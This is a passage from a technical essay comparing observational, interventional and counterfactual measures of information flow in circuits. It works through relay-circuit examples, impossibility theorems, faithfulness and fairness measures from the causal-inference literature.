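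If the output is M AND Z and M is a fair bit, flipping M flips the output only when Z is 1. When Z is also fair, the influence is 0.5 bits. When Z is 1 on one trial in a million, the influence is a millionth of a bit. This is more useful than the original definition, which gives only a "yes".

### A visible part and a masked part

I(M; X | W) is written as an ordinary conditional mutual information, so it may not be obvious how it differs from an observational measure. We can see the difference by applying the chain rule to I(M; X, W), the information that the transmission and the noise jointly carry about the message. Taking the noise first gives

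I(M; X, W) = I(M; W) + I(M; X | W) = 0 + I(M; X | W)

because the noise is independent of the message. Taking the transmission first gives

I(M; X, W) = I(M; X) + I(M; W | X)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

I(M; X | W) = I(M; X) + I(M; W | X)

Dutta and colleagues call the first term on the right the statistically visible part and the second the masked part. An observer can calculate the visible part from recordings of M and X. The masked part is the further information about M that someone who already knows X would gain from learning the noise. The counterfactual measure is therefore what an observational measure of this edge would be if the observer could see the noise and knew that it was noise.

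Experiments that set M don't reveal the masked part either if each run draws fresh noise. The distribution of transmissions is the same as when M is observed, so these experiments detect a change only if I(M; X) is above zero.

### The relay circuit in bits

Let M be fair, and let Z be 1 on only 10% of trials. The entropy of Z is then 0.469 bits. M XOR Z is still a fair bit, because M is, and once we know M the only remaining uncertainty is about Z. So

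visible part = I(M; M XOR Z) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Someone who sees M XOR Z can guess M and be right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Learning Z removes all of it:

masked part = I(M; Z | M XOR Z) = 0.469 − 0 = 0.469 bits

The total is 1 bit, as the flipping formula predicts, since flipping M always flips M XOR Z.

The edge that carries Z has zero influence, because once we fix the noise, changing M can't change Z. Yet Z has M-information flow, because I(M; Z | M XOR Z) is 0.469 bits. We just used the same expression for the masked part of M XOR Z. In the counterfactual account, those 0.469 bits belong to M XOR Z and are hidden by the noise. M-information flow also assigns them to the edge that carries Z.

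The same calculation with a fair Z gives the right-hand column:

| Quantity, in bits | Z is 1 on 10% of trials | Z is 1 on 50% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| M XOR Z: visible part | 0.531 | 0 |
| M XOR Z: masked part | 0.469 | 1 |
| M XOR Z: total influence | 1 | 1 |
| Z: total influence | 0 | 0 |
| Z: information about M given M XOR Z | 0.469 | 1 |

Making Z noisier moves all the influence on M XOR Z from the visible part to the masked part. It also raises the M-information flow on Z to one bit. The nodes compute the same functions in both columns, and neither total changes.

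Dutta and colleagues give a version of the fair case in which the masked part matters to people. A company shows a job advertisement to men whose coding skills are above a threshold and to women whose skills are below it. If gender and skill are independent and each is evenly split, half the men and half the women see the advertisement, so the decision contains no visible information about gender. But changing any person's gender, with their skill fixed, would reverse the decision, so gender has 1 bit of influence, all of it masked. The highly skilled women never see an advertisement that is relevant to them.

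Sani and colleagues use the fair case to show how little recordings of M and X alone reveal about influence. Suppose M and X look like independent fair coins. A node that ignores M and sends a random bit fits the data, and the influence is 0 bits. A node that copies M on half the trials and inverts it on the other half also fits, but the influence is 1 bit. These two cases are the two edges of the relay circuit, considered separately.

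In general, the influence is at least I(M; X), because the masked part can't be negative, and at most H(M), because a transmission can't convey more information about M than M contains.

### Which variables are safe to condition on

Someone who has recorded part of the noise can recover part of the masked influence. If G is any function of the noise alone, Dutta and colleagues show that

I(M; X | G) ≤ I(M; X | W)

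This holds because G and W are both independent of M. Before seeing X, someone who knows either G or W still has the full uncertainty H(M). After seeing X, someone who knows all of W is at least as certain about M as someone who knows only G. Conditioning on part of the noise can therefore underestimate the influence but never overestimate it. Dutta and colleagues also prove that whenever the influence has a masked part, conditioning on some function of the noise reveals at least some of it.

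These guarantees require that G does not depend on M. Suppose a biased coding test gives each applicant the score M + U, where M is gender and U is ability, both fair bits. The company instead bases its decision on U alone, which it learns from samples of the applicant's code. M has no influence on the decision, yet the information between M and the decision, given the test score, is 0.5 bits. In the half of cases where the score is 1, exactly one of M and U is 1, so the decision reveals M.

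The edge carrying Z in the relay circuit gets its M-information flow in the same way, because M XOR Z is not a function of the noise alone. M-information flow allows conditioning on any other transmissions, including those that M has influenced. Conditioning only on transmissions that contain nothing but noise would prevent these false positives, but we would need to know how the circuit computes the transmissions to identify which ones qualify.

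Conditioning on noise also handles cancellation correctly. If the company used the biased score M + U but subtracted a second feature equal to M, its decision would again be U. M influences both features, and both feed into the decision, but the two influences cancel, so changing M with U fixed leaves the decision unchanged.

### Influence without recoverable information

Counterfactual influence can also mark edges that are useless for carrying the message. Venkatesh and colleagues give an example with three independent fair bits, M, Z1 and Z2. B0 sends M XOR Z2 to A1, the pair [M, Z1] to B1, and Z1 to C1. Those three nodes forward what they receive to B2, which outputs M. No node sends Z2 by itself or keeps it in memory.

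M influences M XOR Z2, because flipping M with Z2 fixed flips the bit. The whole path from B0 through A1 to B2 is therefore influenced. But without Z2, M XOR Z2 is a coin flip independent of M and of everything else in the circuit, so it gives B2 and every later node no information about M. The graded measure doesn't help, since it assigns 1 bit to this edge, the same as to an edge that carries M itself.

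This is because the whole bit is masked in the decomposition, meaning that someone with access to all past noise could recover it. In the original relay circuit, B2 receives the noise it needs. Here, the network no longer transmits that noise, but the formula still conditions on it. M-information flow conditions only on what the network is still transmitting, so it does not mark this edge.

Whether this is a defect depends on why someone is measuring influence. It clearly is a defect if the goal is to trace where the message can still be recovered. But if B2 acted on M XOR Z2, its action on each trial would still depend on M, even though nobody could work out M from the action.

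Dutta and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their hiring example. If the bit that masks gender is a coin flip rather than coding skill, the rule randomizes the decision, and one could even see it as a safeguard against discrimination. The influence is 1 bit in both cases. Deciding whether that influence is harmful requires knowing what the noise represents, which isn't part of the formula.

The measures disagree differently on the edge carrying Z1. M does not influence it, and it has no M-information flow. Only the modified definition marks it, by conditioning on M XOR Z1, a function of the pair [M, Z1].

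Any edge that is informative about M on its own satisfies every definition. The disagreements all concern edges that are not, as the main examples show:

| Circuit and transmission | Informative alone | M-information flow | Modified M-information flow | Counterfactual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, fair Z: M XOR Z | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Relay, fair Z: Z | no | yes | yes | no |
| Circuit with the pair [M, Z]: M XOR Z at time 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
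| Circuit with the pair [M, Z]: Z at time 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Circuit that discards Z2: M XOR Z2 | no | no | no | yes |
| Circuit that discards Z2: [M, Z1] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Circuit that discards Z2: Z1 | no | no | yes | no |

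## Why no observational measure can guarantee paths and match counterfactual influence

M-information flow guarantees an unbroken path, but in the relay circuit it also marks the edges that carry Z, which M does not influence. The modified version does the same. In *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh and colleagues proved that no formula based on recordings can both guarantee a path and match counterfactual influence in every circuit.

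### The theorem and its published proof

The theorem states that any observational definition of information flow with the information path property will, in some instances, mark edges that M does not counterfactually influence. (The path property is the guarantee of an unbroken marked path from an input node to any node whose transmissions depend on M.)

The theorem isn't limited to measures based on mutual information. It applies even if a definition combines transmissions from every time step, uses any formula and draws on unlimited trials. It therefore covers pruning, which uses several time steps at once, as well as measures not yet invented. However, "in some instances" means only that at least one troublesome circuit exists, so the theorem doesn't establish how common such circuits are.

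The proof uses the relay circuit. Let X1 and X2 be the bits that B0 sends to A1 and C1, and let X3 and X4 be the bits that A1 and C1 send on to B2. Since A1 and C1 only copy, X1 and X3 both equal M XOR Z, and X2 and X4 both equal Z. With M and Z fair, the joint distribution has four entries:

| M | X1 X2 X3 X4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 0 | 1/4 |
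| 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1/4 |

Swapping the two routes in this table, X1 with X2 and X3 with X4, doesn't change the distribution. The rows for M = 0 stay the same, and the rows for M = 1, which are equally likely, turn into each other. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude "by basic symmetry" that a measure that marks X1 and X3 must also mark X2 and X4. The path property requires the measure to mark at least one route, so it marks both, including the one that carries only Z.

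### Swapping the two routes

The symmetry argument applies only to measures that treat all edges alike. A program that searches for paths in alphabetical order and stops at the first one it finds would mark only the route through A1, which happens to be the right one, and it would still be observational. Alphabetical order is an arbitrary reason to prefer an edge, but a neuroscientist might have a better one, such as a thicker nerve tract.

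A slightly different argument, which Venkatesh and colleagues do not give, closes this gap. It uses a second circuit in which B0 sends Z to A1 and M XOR Z to C1. Everything else stays the same, so A1 and C1 copy their bits and B2 takes the XOR.

| M | Z | Original circuit: X1 X2 X3 X4 | Swapped circuit: X1 X2 X3 X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
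| 1 | 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 |

An observer records M and the four transmissions but never sees which trials had Z = 0 inside B0. Without the Z column, the two circuits have the same joint distribution. The proof then takes four steps:

1. An observational measure depends only on the joint distribution, so it marks the same edges in both circuits.

2. B2 outputs M in both circuits, so the path property requires a marked path from B0 to B2.

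3. That path goes through A1 or C1. (The model also includes silent edges between all other pairs of nodes, which always carry 0. M does not influence those either, so a marked path that used one would already prove the theorem.)

4. If the marked path goes through A1, it carries only Z in the swapped circuit. If it goes through C1, it carries only Z in the original circuit.

So the measure marks an edge without counterfactual influence in at least one of the two circuits. If we choose a circuit by coin toss, any observational measure with the path property will mark such an edge at least half the time, however many trials we record.

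The argument works even if M is biased, but Z must be exactly fair. Regardless of how often M is 0 or 1, both circuits produce 0000 and 1111 half the time each when M is 0, and 1010 and 0101 half the time each when M is 1. If Z were 1 on 10% of trials, then when M is 1, the original circuit would produce 1010 on 90% of trials and the swapped circuit on 10%.

We can also see the problem by writing Z' for M XOR Z. Like Z, Z' is a fair bit independent of M. Since Z equals M XOR Z', we can describe the original circuit's recordings as if Z' were the noise and B0 had computed Z from it. This description is wrong because M is a cause of Z'. Venkatesh and colleagues rule out such descriptions by requiring that M not cause the noise. But that requirement concerns how B0 works, and we can't determine from the recordings whether a given bit meets it.

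### Missing an edge and marking one wrongly

No observational measure can match counterfactual influence in both circuits, even without the path property, because the distribution is the same and the influenced edges are different. The path property only determines which kind of mistake the measure makes:

| Routes that the measure marks | If A1 carries M XOR Z | If C1 carries M XOR Z |
|---|---|---|
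| Neither | misses the A route | misses the C route |
| Both | wrongly marks the C route | wrongly marks the A route |
| Only the A route | correct | wrongly marks A and misses C |
| Only the C route | wrongly marks C and misses A | correct |

Testing each edge alone for mutual information with M gives the first row. M influences every transmission that statistically depends on it, so this test never marks an edge wrongly. But it misses an edge carrying M XOR Z when Z is a fair bit, which breaks the path. M-information flow gives the second row, and the alphabetical search gives the third.

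I would choose between the first two rows based on which kind of mistake is worse for the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants to claim that a brain region would have behaved differently under another stimulus should prefer missing some edges to marking extra ones. A researcher who wants to find every place where two recordings together could reveal M should prefer the extra marks, since Z reveals M to someone who also has M XOR Z.

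### Interventions do not separate the two circuits

The theorem of Venkatesh and colleagues covers only observational measures, but we can't tell the same two circuits apart by intervening on M and on the transmissions either.

The two circuits differ only inside B0. In both, B0 sends two equal bits when M is 0 and two unequal bits when M is 1, with each of the two possible pairs equally likely. Everything after B0 works in the same way. So if an experimenter sets M, replaces some of the transmissions, or does both, and B0 draws fresh noise on every run, the results have the same distribution in both circuits:

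| Intervention | B2's output, original | B2's output, swapped | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set M to 1 | 1 | 1 | always 1 |
| Hold X1 at 0 | Z | M XOR Z | a fair coin, independent of M |
| Hold X2 at 0 | M XOR Z | Z | a fair coin, independent of M |
| Hold X1 and X2 at 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 |

Repeating a trial with the same noise but a different M would distinguish the two circuits. With Z held at 0, changing M from 0 to 1 flips the bit sent through A1 in the original circuit and the bit sent through C1 in the swapped one.

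The same ambiguity can occur on a single edge. Recordings look the same for the two nodes Sani and colleagues compared, one that ignores M and one that copies or inverts it at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses an equivalent example in which setting the cause reveals no more than observing it.

The data contain too few numbers to determine counterfactual influence. With one binary cause and one binary effect, the noise on each trial selects one of four functions from cause to effect. As *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) explains, describing how often each function occurs takes three free probabilities. Experiments supply only two, which are how often the effect is 0 for each value of the cause.

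The ambiguity grows with the size of the system. Emadi builds models from m separate modules, each of which outputs either pure noise or the noise XORed with its input. The 2^m possible models all agree under every intervention that fixes variables to constants. Likewise, if ten relay circuits each pass M to the next, and the two routes in each circuit can be swapped, then 1,024 different chains produce the same results under every such intervention.

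This differs from the more familiar problem of two models that agree only because the data lack the cases where they would differ. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained on three-digit images in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images of the same type, but when a single digit was edited, they disagreed with labels based on shape in 26% of cases. The edits revealed this because they produced combinations of shape and colour that were missing from the data, which more images of the original type would not have done. In the relay circuit, every combination of M and Z already occurs in the recordings, so an intervention would add no new combination.

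Some statisticians would object that a difference no experiment can detect isn't worth arguing about. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes this concern, which goes back to Philip Dawid. We can never observe the noise of the same trial under two different interventions, so claims about how the two would compare are untestable. I think the objection is right about a sealed B0. If we can only set its input and read its outputs, we should report that M influences one of the two routes and that we don't know which. But the wiring inside B0 is still a physical fact. Someone who opens the node can look for the part that computes the XOR, and someone who controls its source of randomness can replay a trial.

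### When the noise arrives on its own edge

Both proofs depend on B0 holding M and drawing Z itself. Suppose instead that A0 sends M to both A1 and C1, and a separate node, C0, draws Z and sends it to both. In one version, A1 computes M XOR Z and C1 passes on Z. In the other, A1 passes on Z and C1 computes M XOR Z.

An experimenter can distinguish the two versions by holding C0's transmissions at 0. The node that computes M XOR Z then sends M, while the other node sends 0 on every trial.

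Observation is also enough here, if the observer records the edges from C0. The node that passes on Z always agrees with C0, and the other node disagrees with it whenever M is 1. We can turn this into a measure by marking an edge if it is informative about M given the time-0 transmissions of nodes that are not input nodes. In the computational system, those transmissions contain only noise. As Dutta and colleagues showed, conditioning on noise alone can't make an edge look influenced when it isn't. For the two edges into B2, the measure gives

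I(M; M XOR Z | Z from C0) = 1 bit

I(M; Z | Z from C0) = 0 bits

This measure gives the correct result for both versions and marks an unbroken path from A0 to B2. In the original relay circuit, where no separate node supplies the noise, it still marks nothing between B0 and B2. It therefore lacks the path property in general and does not contradict the theorem. But M-information flow marks Z even when C0 supplies it. In that circuit, the wrong mark is due to M-information flow itself, since another observational measure avoids it.

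This measure works only if we know that C0 has no access to M. The computational system guarantees this for any node at time 0 whose transmissions are independent of M, but a real circuit might not. If C0 received M and sent M XOR Z' for some hidden fair bit Z', its recordings would look like fair coin flips. A1 would then compute M XOR M XOR Z', which is Z', and M's influence would travel through C1. Holding C0's transmissions at 0 would show what A1 and C1 do with them, but not whether M influences those transmissions.

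### How special the cancellation is

The proofs also rely on Z being exactly fair. In M XOR Z, changing M from 0 to 1 raises the result when Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1. These effects cancel on average only if they are equally frequent. We can show that every example of influence without mutual information needs such a coincidence if the variables take finitely many values and the functions stay fixed.

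As before, write the transmission on an edge as X = g(M, W), and suppose that every value of M can occur. For any two message values m and m' and any transmission value x,

P(X = x | M = m) − P(X = x | M = m') = sum over w of P(W = w) × c(w)

Here c(w) is 1 if only g(m, w) equals x, −1 if only g(m', w) equals x, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that M influences the edge. Then there are values m, m' and w* for which g(m, w*) and g(m', w*) differ. Let x be g(m, w*), so that c(w*) = 1.

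2. The noise consists of independent sources, so P(W = w) is a product of one probability for each source. The whole difference is therefore a polynomial in those probabilities.

3. This polynomial is not zero everywhere. If every source took its value in w* with certainty, the difference would be 1.

4. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, like a few points on a line or a curve in a square. Someone who picked the noise probabilities at random from a continuous range would have no chance of landing on such a set.

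5. If I(M; X) is zero, the difference must be zero. So an influenced edge has zero mutual information with M only for noise distributions in a set of measure zero.

For M XOR Z, where Z is 1 with probability q, the polynomial is ±(1 − 2q), which is zero only at q = 1/2. A network has finitely many edges, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. So for almost every noise distribution, the simplest test marks exactly the counterfactually influenced edges and therefore guarantees unbroken paths, as counterfactual influence does.

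The same reasoning shows that the theorem depends on exact cancellation. If two circuits have the same distribution but different influenced edges, then M influences some edge in only one of them. That edge is independent of M in the circuit where M doesn't influence it. The distributions are the same, so the edge is also independent of M in the other circuit, where M does influence it.

### Faithfulness

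Researchers who study causal discovery, the inference of causal graphs from data, have argued about such coincidences for decades. Many of their algorithms assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent, or independent given certain others, only when the graph implies it. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give the example of a window and a thermostat. Opening the window lets in cold air but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the two effects balance exactly, the room's temperature is independent of the window, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness will infer that the window has no effect. M XOR Z is unfaithful for a similar reason, but its opposing effects occur on different trials.

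The polynomial argument above follows the standard defence of faithfulness. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013; first published in 1995) used it to show that, for any graph over discrete variables, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to a much wider range of networks. They show that any unfaithful network has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful.

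These results do not transfer directly to circuits like ours, because Meek lets every conditional probability in the network vary. A node that computes a fixed function of its inputs has conditional probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so a network of such nodes is one of the measure-zero exceptions. Boeken and colleagues list deterministic relations as another cause of unfaithfulness, and the relay circuit has many of them. Since A1 only copies, X1 adds no information about M once we know X3, even though M acts on X1 directly. The circuit is therefore unfaithful however biased Z is. The derivation above avoids this problem because it keeps the functions fixed, varies only the noise, and uses only the dependence between M and one edge at a time.

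### Almost cancelling is nearly as bad

The theorem matters in practice even though it concerns a set of measure zero. We have only a finite number of trials, not the true distribution, so an influence that nearly cancels is hard to distinguish from one that cancels exactly.

If Z is 1 with probability 0.49, M XOR Z agrees with M on 51% of trials. The influence is still a full bit, but only about 0.0003 bits of it are visible. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 20,000 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and testing many edges requires more trials.

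The problem gets worse as more noise enters. Suppose that an edge carries M XOR Z1 XOR ... XOR Zk, and that the noise bits have probabilities q1, ..., qk of being 1. The difference that the test must detect has the size

|1 − 2q1| × |1 − 2q2| × ... × |1 − 2qk|

Each factor is at most 1, so the product can be tiny even if no single bit is close to fair. With ten noise bits that are each 1 on a quarter of trials, the product is about 0.001, and the same test needs about 8 million trials. If we instead pick every q at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a difference below 0.01 grows quickly with the number of noise bits:

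| Noise bits | Chance that the difference is below 0.01 | Chance that it is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 0 |
| 3 | 16% | 0 |
| 5 | 51% | 0 |
| 10 | 98% | 0 |

Detecting a difference as large as 0.01 takes about 78,000 trials. So with ten noise bits, the coincidence is never exact, but it is almost always too close to tell from an exact one in practice.

Meek anticipated this, writing that the interesting questions about learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) measured how much of the space of possible connection strengths such violations occupy in linear networks with Gaussian noise. They drew the strength of each connection uniformly between −1 and 1 and counted a network as nearly unfaithful if some correlation that should be present was smaller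 than a threshold. The exact violations form surfaces of zero volume, but the threshold thickens each surface into a slab, and larger and denser networks have more of these surfaces, with more curvature. They found that the slabs can fill a large share of the space even for ten nodes with an average of two neighbours each and a threshold of 0.01.

For any one faithful network, a standard discovery algorithm eventually gets the right answer as the sample grows. But no sample size is large enough for all faithful networks, because some are arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones. The volumes that Uhler and colleagues computed apply only to Gaussian variables. *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) points out that near-unfaithfulness can be defined in many ways for discrete variables, so there is no single agreed threshold for them.

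### Where cancellation is exact

"Measure zero" also depends on a way of picking the noise distribution at random, and many systems don't get their noise distribution that way. For example, someone who encrypts a message with a random key deliberately makes the key's bits exactly fair, because any bias would leak information.

Parity tasks have the same property. In these tasks, a network reports whether the number of ones in its input is odd. If all inputs are equally likely, a unit that computes the parity of the first five bits is independent of each of those bits, although flipping any one of them always changes the unit's value. The same is true of addition modulo a fixed number, for variables with more than two values.

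Balanced datasets, which many researchers would recommend, are probably the most common case in which an observational measure misses influence. In a deterministic network, the noise is everything in the input except the message, so whoever assembles the dataset also chooses the noise distribution. Suppose the message is the colour of a handwritten digit, red or green, and the dataset contains equally many even and odd digits in each colour. A hidden unit is active for red even digits and green odd digits. It is active for half the red images and half the green ones, so its mutual information with colour is exactly zero. Yet changing the colour of any image would switch the unit on or off.

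The polynomial argument suggests a remedy. We can make 70% of the digits even in both colours, without changing the network. Colour is still independent of the digit, but the unit is now active for 70% of red images and 30% of green ones, so its activity gives about 0.12 bits of information about colour when the colours are equally common. An unbalanced test set can therefore reveal an influence that a balanced one hides, without replaying single trials. Biasing the noise in this way is also an intervention, though not on M or a transmission. Emadi's result explicitly excludes such interventions, and in the relay circuit they would require access to the coin inside B0.

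## Other impossibility results, and what the data can still bound

The proof of the theorem on information paths uses two circuits that produce the same recordings but differ in which edges M influences. Similar pairs exist in problems that don't involve paths, and observational measures can't distinguish those either.

### Disparity that permitted features do not explain

US employment law allows an employer to use a requirement that affects groups unequally if the business needs it. For example, a fire service may test how much applicants can lift. Dutta and colleagues wanted to measure how much a protected attribute influences a decision, excluding any influence explained by permitted features such as lifting ability.

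Let M be the attribute, D the decision, T the permitted features and R the remaining features. The model computes D from T and R. The total influence is I(M; D | W), the counterfactual measure from before. Dutta and colleagues require six properties of a measure of the unexplained part:

1. It is zero if M has no counterfactual influence on D.
2. It is positive if D has unique information about M, in the sense of partial information decomposition, that T lacks.
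3. It detects masked influence. It must be positive if D = M XOR U, where M and U are independent fair bits and M is one of the features in R. It must be zero if we can split the noise into two parts, Wa and Wb, so that (M, Wa) and (D, Wb) are independent given T.
4. It equals the total influence if T is empty.
5. It does not increase when a feature moves from R to T.
6. It is zero if T contains all the features.

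The second half of property 3 covers a model that adds unrelated noise, U2, to a biased but permitted score, M + U1. With U1 in Wa and U2 in Wb, the independence holds, so the score fully explains the disparity.

A simpler measure would count only the influence that reaches the decision D without passing through the score T, but it can miss influence that T does not explain. Suppose that T is M + U, R is U, and the model computes T − R, which is M. All of M's influence passes through T, so the simpler measure is zero. But if M and U are independent fair bits, T gives only 0.5 bits of information about M, while D gives 1 bit, because the model uses R to remove the noise U. Dutta and colleagues count this extra information as unexplained. Their measure is the unique information that (D, Wb) has about (M, Wa) relative to T, minimised over all ways of splitting the noise into Wa and Wb. It has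 all six properties, but computing it requires the causal model.

They then prove that no observational measure has all six. Both of their examples use the decision rule D = T XOR R and the second feature R = M. In the first example, the permitted score T is M XOR U, so the decision is U. In the second, T is U, so the decision is M XOR U.

| M | U | First example: T, R, D | Second example: T, R, D |
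|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

M and U are fair, so swapping the last two rows shows that M, T, R and D have the same joint distribution in both examples. Property 1 requires the measure to be zero in the first example, and property 3 requires it to be positive in the second.

Inspecting the model wouldn't help here, because the rule is the same in both examples. In the relay circuit, someone could look inside B0, but here they would have to find out whether the attribute affects the test score. Property 3 is unattainable even on its own. If neither feature is permitted, its second half requires a value of zero in the first example, while its first half still requires a positive value in the second.

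Dutta and colleagues offer three observational substitutes. The first is the unique information that D has about M relative to T, defined as the smallest value of I(M; D | T) over all joint distributions that keep the recorded distributions of the pairs (M, D) and (M, T). The other two are ordinary conditional mutual informations, where R' stands for some features the analyst picks from R.

| Property | Unique information | I(M; D \| T) | I(M; D \| T, R') |
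|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero without influence | yes | not always | not always |
| 2. Detects unique information | yes | yes | not always |
| 3. Detects masked influence | no | if T determines the mask | if T and R' determine the mask |
| 4. Equals the total if T is empty | no | no | no |
| 5. Does not increase as T grows | yes | no | no |
| 6. Zero if T contains everything | yes | yes | yes |

Unique information is zero when M has no influence, but it can greatly understate the influence M does have. Suppose that T = U1, R = M + U2, and the decision is T + R, where M, U1 and U2 are fair bits. The unique information is about 0.31 bits, while the counterfactual measure of Dutta and colleagues is 1 bit.

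How much this matters depends on whether masked influence is a concern. Someone who only cares about visible disparity can drop property 3 and replace the total influence in property 4 with I(M; D). Unique information then satisfies all the remaining properties.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a more general result about their three levels of seeing, doing and imagining. They consider structural causal models with no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. The noise sources may depend on one another, and several variables may share a source.

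If one such model is the true one, a higher level collapses to a lower one when every model that matches its answers to all lower-level questions also matches its answers to all higher-level questions. By the theorem, the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero. So for almost every model, at least one interventional question cannot be answered from observations, and at least one counterfactual question cannot be answered from interventions.

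For the step from observation to intervention, the proof constructs a rival model. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, the rival has a single hidden source that sets them all. This rival can reproduce any joint distribution, but setting one of its variables changes none of the others. If no variable in the true model affects any other, the rival adds an effect that never shows up in recordings.

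Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an effect, with two fair noise bits, U1 and U2. In the true model, M = U1 and X = U2. In the rival model, M is 1 exactly when U1 and U2 are equal, and X equals U1, except that X is also 1 if M = 1, U1 = 0 and U2 = 1. Without intervention, this exception never occurs, because M is 0 whenever the noise bits differ. In recordings, M and X therefore behave like two independent fair coins under both models. Setting M to 1 allows the exception, so X is then 1 on 75% of trials in the rival model, compared with 50% in the true model.

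To show that interventions generally don't determine counterfactuals, the proof changes which outcomes go together on a trial. Suppose that a node ignores M and sends a random bit, applying the function "always 0" on half the trials and "always 1" on the other half. On the same small share of each half, we replace "always 0" with "copy M" and "always 1" with "invert M". Whatever M is, one of the new functions gives 0 and the other gives 1, so every interventional frequency stays the same, but M now influences the node on some trials. Such a change is possible whenever the relationship between the variables is partly random. It isn't possible if X always copies M, which is one of the exceptional cases where experiments determine the counterfactuals.

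Emadi measures the distance between levels as the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-level answers once the lower-level ones are known. It takes m bits to specify the right model among the 2^m modular models that agree under every intervention fixing variables to constants. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to models whose variables summarise those of a more detailed model, so grouping neurons into larger units does not avoid the problem either.

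### Whether there is an influence, and how large it is

The hierarchy theorem is compatible with the earlier result that, for almost every noise distribution, an edge that M influences also has mutual information with M. The theorem concerns whether lower-level data determine the answer to every higher-level question, including all exact probabilities. Recordings can show whether M influences an edge without determining the size of the influence.

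The earlier result also assumes that M is independent of the noise. Recordings of M and X alone can't establish this causal assumption. The rival model in the example violates it, because it computes M from the same bits that determine X. Without the assumption, a dependence between M and X might come from a shared source. If an experimenter assigns M at random, the dependence can only come from M's influence.

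Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general argument against causal inference. Much of their chapter covers what researchers can infer from data combined with partial knowledge of the causal graph.

The extra knowledge cannot come from the data, though. Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the theorem in which the exceptional models are "meager", a topological notion of smallness, and so no amount of data could verify that the true model is one of them. Any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experiments in general must therefore be statistically unverifiable. This holds even if we know the time order of all the variables, as we do in the unrolled network.

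*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that language models are a special case in which all three levels coincide, at least for questions that condition only on the root variable. For these questions, the probabilities take the same form at each level, although a counterfactual still means something different from an observation. This excludes questions like the earlier one about a node that received a 1 and sent a 0, because they also condition on what the node did.

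### When several sets of variables carry the same information

The results so far concern influence that doesn't show up in recordings. *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) analyses a different problem, which redundancy causes for measures of how strongly a variable X affects a target Y.

A Markov boundary of Y is a minimal set of variables that, once known, makes all the other recorded variables uninformative about Y. Wang and Wang call a system degenerate if the target has more than one Markov boundary. The relay circuit's output has five: M alone, and the four pairs made of a copy of M XOR Z and a copy of Z. Real data can come close to this. In breast cancer studies, several different sets of genes predict survival almost equally well.

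Wang and Wang propose four criteria for a measure of the strength of X's effect on Y:

- We can calculate the strength from the joint distribution of the recorded variables.
- If Y has only one Markov boundary and X is not in it, the strength is zero.
- If Y has only one Markov boundary and X is in it, the strength is at least I(X; Y | the rest of the boundary).
- A small enough change in the joint distribution changes the strength by as little as we like.

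They prove that if X is in some of Y's Markov boundaries but not all of them, no measure meets all four criteria. The argument adds a little noise in two different places. Suppose X and V are always the same fair bit, and Y equals both. If we replace V with an unrelated random bit on a tiny fraction of trials, X becomes the only Markov boundary, and the strength of X must be at least 1 bit. If we instead replace X on a tiny fraction of trials, V becomes the only boundary, and the strength of X must be zero. Both distributions can be as close to the original as we like, so by the last criterion, the strength of X in the original would have to be both at least 1 bit and zero.

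The earlier observational measures fail on different criteria. Conditioning on all the other variables gives I(X; Y | V), which is close to zero when V is slightly noisy, even though X should get 1 bit. Taking the maximum over subsets gives X almost 1 bit when X is the noisy copy, even though it should get zero. A counterfactual measure fails the first criterion instead, because its value depends on which of the two variables Y uses.

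This kind of redundancy is unavoidable in a fully recorded feedforward network without connections that skip layers. Each hidden layer determines the output, so unless the output is constant, it has a Markov boundary within every layer, and no node can belong to all of these boundaries. Wang and Wang recommend that analysts in such cases list the possible explanations of the target instead of assigning strengths. They also give a test for degeneracy, which finds one Markov boundary, leaves out each of its members in turn, and checks whether the remaining variables contain another.

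Intervening often resolves this ambiguity, unlike the one in the relay circuit. If we set X and V to different values, Y follows the one it uses. Wang and Wang show that whenever X is in some boundaries but not all, some combination of X and the other variables never occurs in the recordings, even though each part of it does. An intervention can create that combination.

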